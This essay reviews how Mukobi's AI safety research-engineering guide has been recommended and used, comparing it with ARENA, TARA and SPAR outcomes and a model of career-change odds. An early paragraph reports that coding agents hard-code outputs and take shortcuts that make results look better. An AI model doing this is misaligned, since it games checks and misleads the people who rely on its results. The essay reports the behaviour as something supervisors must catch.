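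By August 2026, AI systems could also do a version of the Level 6 task. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, an AI agent gets a paper with one results figure removed. The agent has an hour, internet access and a seventh of a powerful GPU to run the experiment and produce the figure. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

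The researchers trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to plan the work and hand the programming to GPT-5.5. A separate GPT-5.5 judge scored the results, partly on how well the figure matched the original and whether the experiment tested what the paper described. Faraday outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the AI-for-science tasks, an area it had not trained on. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had favored it.

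Faraday also had GPT-5.5 available as its programmer, so better coding is unlikely to explain its improvement over GPT-5.5 alone. Falck and colleagues found that Faraday was more likely to implement the mechanism behind a paper's claim instead of hard-coding the output, and to avoid shortcuts that made its results look better. Human engineers who supervise coding agents need to catch the same hard-coding and shortcuts. One hour on one figure is a much smaller job than Rahtz's replication, but fairly close to getting "the most important graph", the middle option in Mukobi's reply about hours.

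In 2022, five working reimplementations from Level 6 were decent evidence to an employer that an applicant could write difficult code. In 2026, an AI agent may have written most of the code, so an interviewer learns more by asking why the applicant trusts the results. Learners could prepare by predicting what a run should show, and by breaking part of the method to see whether the result disappears.

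In 2026, Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind still wanted more software engineering, which it needed to fit safety features into Gemini. That job involves understanding a large system, so it is closer to Jones's pull-request test than to reproducing a paper alone. Wiblin also notes that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, so a greater need for engineers relative to researchers does not mean many vacancies.

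Employers also want people who need little supervision, because many technical safety organisations have too few senior staff to train all the promising juniors who apply. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* adds that skills in research management, operations and evaluations (tests of what AI models can or will do) are in high demand. It recommends learning two tools that Mukobi's guide doesn't cover: Inspect, which is used to build evaluations, and TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models.

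AI tools speed up some kinds of research more than others. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes how one research project changed when it moved from toy models to real ones. With toy models, the researchers mostly wrote small variations on an algorithm and tested them in under an hour, which suits automation well. With real models, runs took more than three hours and the results were harder to interpret, so the researchers had to think more carefully about which variations to try. The researcher who wrote the post guessed that another 6 to 12 months of better tools might make this work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Deciding which experiments are worth running is closer to the guide's Level 7 than to its Level 6, and learners may now gain more from practising it than from learning to write code quickly.

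## Use by career advisers and training programmes

Career advisers and forum users have recommended Mukobi's guide since the month he posted it, but there is no known record of anyone teaching a course from it, and nobody has published results for the people who followed it. The training programmes that do publish results teach from other materials, so their figures only roughly indicate what the guide's readers might expect.

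### Recommendations

The guide is one of eight overviews in 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources that the careers organisation published in June 2025 and still had online in July 2026. 80,000 Hours drew up the list with its advisers to show what they recommend most often. The list also includes Mukobi's 2024 research advice and ARENA's curriculum. The guide's inclusion is decent evidence that advisers still thought it worth recommending almost three years after it came out. But 80,000 Hours doesn't say why it chose each item or how many people used it. An adviser could easily suggest the guide as an overview of the skills involved to someone who then studies from newer material.

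The EA Forum copy of *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* ends with a list of 26 posts and comments that link to it, counting cross-posts separately. Fifteen date from 2022, four from 2023 and seven from 2025. One, an "AI safety starter pack" from March 2022, is older than the guide, so its author must have added the link later. Three are comments in a July 2025 question-and-answer session with career advisers. People clearly kept finding the guide, but some of the links are just entries in weekly or monthly digests.

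The forum user ojorgensen recommended the guide within weeks of its publication, in *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF* (2022), for people who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals and weren't yet ready for a job. The other suggestions for engineers were MLAB, the ML Safety Scholars course and Jacob Hilton's deep-learning curriculum. ojorgensen had not attended the main programmes, but guessed that people would get the most from such resources in person with a mentor, and by far the least alone. Mukobi also warns about solo study. ojorgensen was unsure how much a mentor adds for engineers who already have enthusiastic study partners.

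Marius Hobbhahn mentions the guide only in passing in *Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees* (2022), as one of several good career guides that he did not intend his mentoring scheme to replace. Mentors and mentees took most of their reading from AGI Safety Fundamentals. The scheme's pilot began in June 2022, before the guide existed, so the guide can't have influenced its results.

The results of the mentoring pilot are still relevant to Mukobi's advice to find a mentor. The pilot had five mentors and 10 to 15 mentees, and a typical pair talked for 30 to 60 minutes every one to four weeks. The three mentees who had finished or nearly finished estimated that it had raised their chances of going further into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points, and that it had saved them between zero and ten months. The mentors agreed that the scheme was only worthwhile for people who could commit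 at least five hours a week. Hobbhahn expected mentors' time to remain the bottleneck, and he advised people midway through a bachelor's degree to apply later. Many beginners at Level 2 would therefore have had to find a mentor elsewhere.

*Building a transformer from scratch* (2022) made more direct use of the guide. A couple with some machine-learning experience turned an exercise that Hilton and Mukobi both recommend into a test of whether someone is ready to apply for alignment jobs. They had to try writing each component before looking at anyone else's code for it, and they allowed themselves to switch to PyTorch's version only after showing that theirs gave the same output for the same input. They suggested 5 to 10 hours for the attention mechanism and surrounding block, 5 for a text classifier, and 5 to 10 each for a small BERT and a small GPT. The total of 20 to 35 hours is a fairly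 small part of the 100 to 200 that Mukobi allows for Level 5.

The couple also trained their models, which Level 5's test does not require. They asked only that a trained model do clearly better than a random one. Their first models were too small to perform well, and keeping them small had saved little time because most of the computation was in the final layer. They thought how hard the work felt mattered more than how many hours it took, and suggested that people who felt very comfortable consider applying for jobs and that people who struggled study for a while first. The exercise is a sensible way to use one part of the guide, and the couple hoped others would make similar challenges from the rest. Their account is evidence that two people found the exercise useful, but the exercise was already common advice.

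### Stanford and other student groups

*The Tree of Life* (2022), Mukobi's plan for Stanford AI Alignment, has students start in a reading group. Promising students who stayed interested would then become core members and train for a particular career. Mukobi thought having them work through published career guides "might get the job done", but expected many to need individual advice or a push to get started. He also planned regular one-to-one meetings and weekly coworking sessions, where members would tell the group what they intended to finish. He wrote the guide partly to plan his support for these students, and it would have suited the aspiring engineers in those sessions well.

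It is unclear whether the group used the guide. In June 2023, Mukobi added a note saying that the group's first year had been quite successful but had "diverged significantly" from some of the plans. Later that year, in *Empowering AI Governance* (2023), he applied for money towards his master's degree and reported that the group had more than 100 active core members and ran three alignment classes, a supervised research programme, paper discussions, hackathons and coworking. He doesn't connect the levels with any of these activities, and there is no known record of the classes using them.

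In the application, Mukobi separately describes the guide as an upskilling plan that "several other budding AI safety researchers have found useful". This is the closest thing to a report on the guide's users, but it is weak evidence because he gives no number and was applying for funding. In his EA Forum profile, he also mentions "helping a few peers upskill" in machine learning for empirical safety work. He may have used the guide for that, but he doesn't say so.

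The influence of the group's supervised research programme is much better documented. In *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)* (2023), BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, explains that it took the programme's name from Stanford and drew heavily on Stanford's materials, and it thanks Mukobi and Aaron Scher for sharing them. The Berkeley programme had 12 researchers and 38 participants in spring 2023. One of the supervisors, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, offered open-source software projects meant to build research engineering skills. These probably gave students some practice with other people's code, which Mukobi's goals don't include.

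By the summer of 2024, SPAR was expanding beyond the Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech groups that had first organised it. According to LessWrong's page *SPAR program*, it is now a part-time remote programme, hosted by Kairos, that pairs aspiring researchers with established ones. Mukobi's work as an organiser has therefore had a more visible influence on training than his guide has.

Other student groups credit different teaching materials. BAISC, at the University of Bristol, bases its sessions on ARENA's curriculum and a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online. MAIA, at MIT, offers its members ARENA with paid teaching assistants. TAISI, in Toronto, describes its fellowship readings as almost a copy of BlueDot's. Three groups are too few to show that nobody teaches from the guide. Their choice makes sense, though, because ARENA and BlueDot have already divided their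 material into sessions, while an organiser using the guide would first have to pick from its long lists of courses and write a timetable.

### Results from taught programmes

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time course for people who can't leave a job or degree for a residential programme and who might otherwise use something like Mukobi's guide. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025 and worked in pairs through parts of ARENA's curriculum. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) reports that the organisers chose 21 of 46 applicants and that 19 finished (90%). To finish, participants had to attend at least ten sessions and present a project.

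Afterwards, 15 of the 19 participants were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety. One was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was so difficult. One participant had accepted a place on a research programme, and three had found part-time AI safety work because of their projects.

Someone who attended every Saturday and did the average amount of extra study would have spent roughly 140 hours on TARA, about as long as one level of the guide takes. TARA's 90% completion rate is therefore weak evidence about how many people would finish all seven levels. TARA also took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to everyone who finished. Mukobi's suggestion that study partners promise each other $20 relies on the same kind of incentive.

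The participants put their chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine put it at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just completed the course with help, but they fit Mukobi's warning.

ARENA published a longer report on its course, which ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. Participants rated their skills out of ten before and after the course. Their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluating language models. It rose from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a small transformer from scratch, the skill closest to the guide's Level 5.

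Participants also estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the content unsupervised. ARENA compares this with the full five weeks, but the estimate covers only the four weeks of taught material, not the final week of projects. By this estimate, they learned more than twice as fast as they would have alone. One participant valued the course less for its speed than for providing the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

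The job outcomes are harder to credit to the course. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had their offers before ARENA began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA and the shared office that hosts it. Eight more were applying, five planned to apply later, and one was heading for an adjacent field. At the end of the course, ARENA could not attribute any confirmed job to it, but expects to learn more about its effect as employers decide on these applications.

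These results don't apply to people studying alone with the guide. ARENA chose its participants with a coding test and interviews, and fewer than one applicant in 20 started the course. Twelve of the 26 who finished had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA says the programme is not entry-level. Many of these people would probably have made good progress without it. Both courses also had teaching assistants, and ARENA's participants could call one over through Slack when they got stuck. Someone studying alone might spend a weekend on a bug without that help.

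A separate problem with the skill ratings is that nobody tested whether participants could do what they said. ARENA tried to allow for this by asking them at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought the ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. A better study would give the same practical task, a few months later, to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. ARENA already has those applicants' coding scores.

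The transition can also take far longer than either course. One senior software developer planned in early 2022 to become an AI safety research engineer in about six months. The developer had funding and completed a machine-learning safety bootcamp, but also emigrated that summer, after the war in Ukraine began. They later thought they had spent too much time reading and taking notes on AGI Safety Fundamentals, when practical engineering suited them better. In 2023 they spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on one research project. It led to a workshop paper, but they wished they had moved on several months earlier and published the results they had by then.

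The developer doesn't mention using Mukobi's guide, and also took part in ARENA and another training programme, MATS, so their experience doesn't show what happens when someone follows the guide alone. That experience is still a good argument against staying at Level 1 for too long. The developer now recommends spending about 60% of the time on theory and 40% on practice, instead of 90% and 10%, and choosing projects that take one or two months. Mukobi's even split between reading and building is close to this 60/40 split.

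### The odds of getting a job

A person could learn everything in the guide and still not find a job in AI safety. In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025), which links to the guide, Dan MacKinlay argues that organisations such as 80,000 Hours encourage career changes without being able to tell whether the encouragement does more good than harm. That would require data on how many applicants succeed and how much they differ in quality, and neither is available. He objects that people are taking expensive risks without knowing the odds. He has no success rates either, so he can't show that advisers overstate the odds by any particular amount.

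His simplest model treats the change as a gamble by someone who stops working to look for a job. While searching, they lose income and career progress worth *c* a year. They make *λ* applications a year, each with a probability *p* of success. The new job would be worth *Δ* more to them each year than the old one, counting pay and impact. At a discount rate of *ρ*, a lasting gain of *Δ* a year is worth *Δ/ρ* today. The search is worthwhile if *λpΔ/ρ* is greater than *c*, so the break-even chance per application is *cρ/(λΔ)*.

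Suppose the search costs $48,000 a year, the person makes 24 applications a year, the job is worth an extra $20,000 a year to them, and the discount rate is 10%. They break even if each application has a 1% chance of success, which gives them about an 11% chance of getting a job after six months and 12 applications. It can be rational to attempt a career change that will probably fail, as long as the person values the work highly enough. The real odds may be worse, because the model treats applications as independent, and someone who is wrong for one job is often wrong for similar ones.

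Applying may be rational for an individual but still bad for the field. A new employee's impact is only the difference between them and whoever would have got the job instead. If the best candidates are only moderately better than the others, each extra applicant soon adds less than they give up by searching, such as the donations they would have made from a salary. If a few candidates are vastly better, it makes sense for many more people to apply. Even then, too many may apply. In one of MacKinlay's examples, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals have reason to keep joining until there are over 178,000. He chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not estimates of how many people should apply.

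MacKinlay is mainly concerned about mid-career professionals, who have the most to lose. Students have less to lose, and so do people who keep a job and follow the guide for 10 hours a week, although the model doesn't count the up to 32 months of evenings this could take. He recommends applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one, and suggests applying for a career-transition grant and treating a refusal as a reason to lower one's expectations. Mukobi prompts readers to start applying for jobs at Level 6, but those who sent a few applications well before then would have some idea of their chances before spending most of the hours.

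The replies on the EA Forum were mild, and none disputed MacKinlay's main argument or supplied the missing success rates, although he had invited 80,000 Hours and several other organisations to correct him. One reader had shared the post with career advisers. Another donated to animal welfare but thought their skills were better suited to AI safety, so changing careers would mean giving up donations to one cause to work on another. MacKinlay accepted that measuring all impact in dollars had hidden several subjective judgements. A third reader suspected that the amount of mathematics had put people off. In another version of the post, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, MacKinlay accepts that a field can reasonably plan for many individual failures, provided it is open with its members about them.
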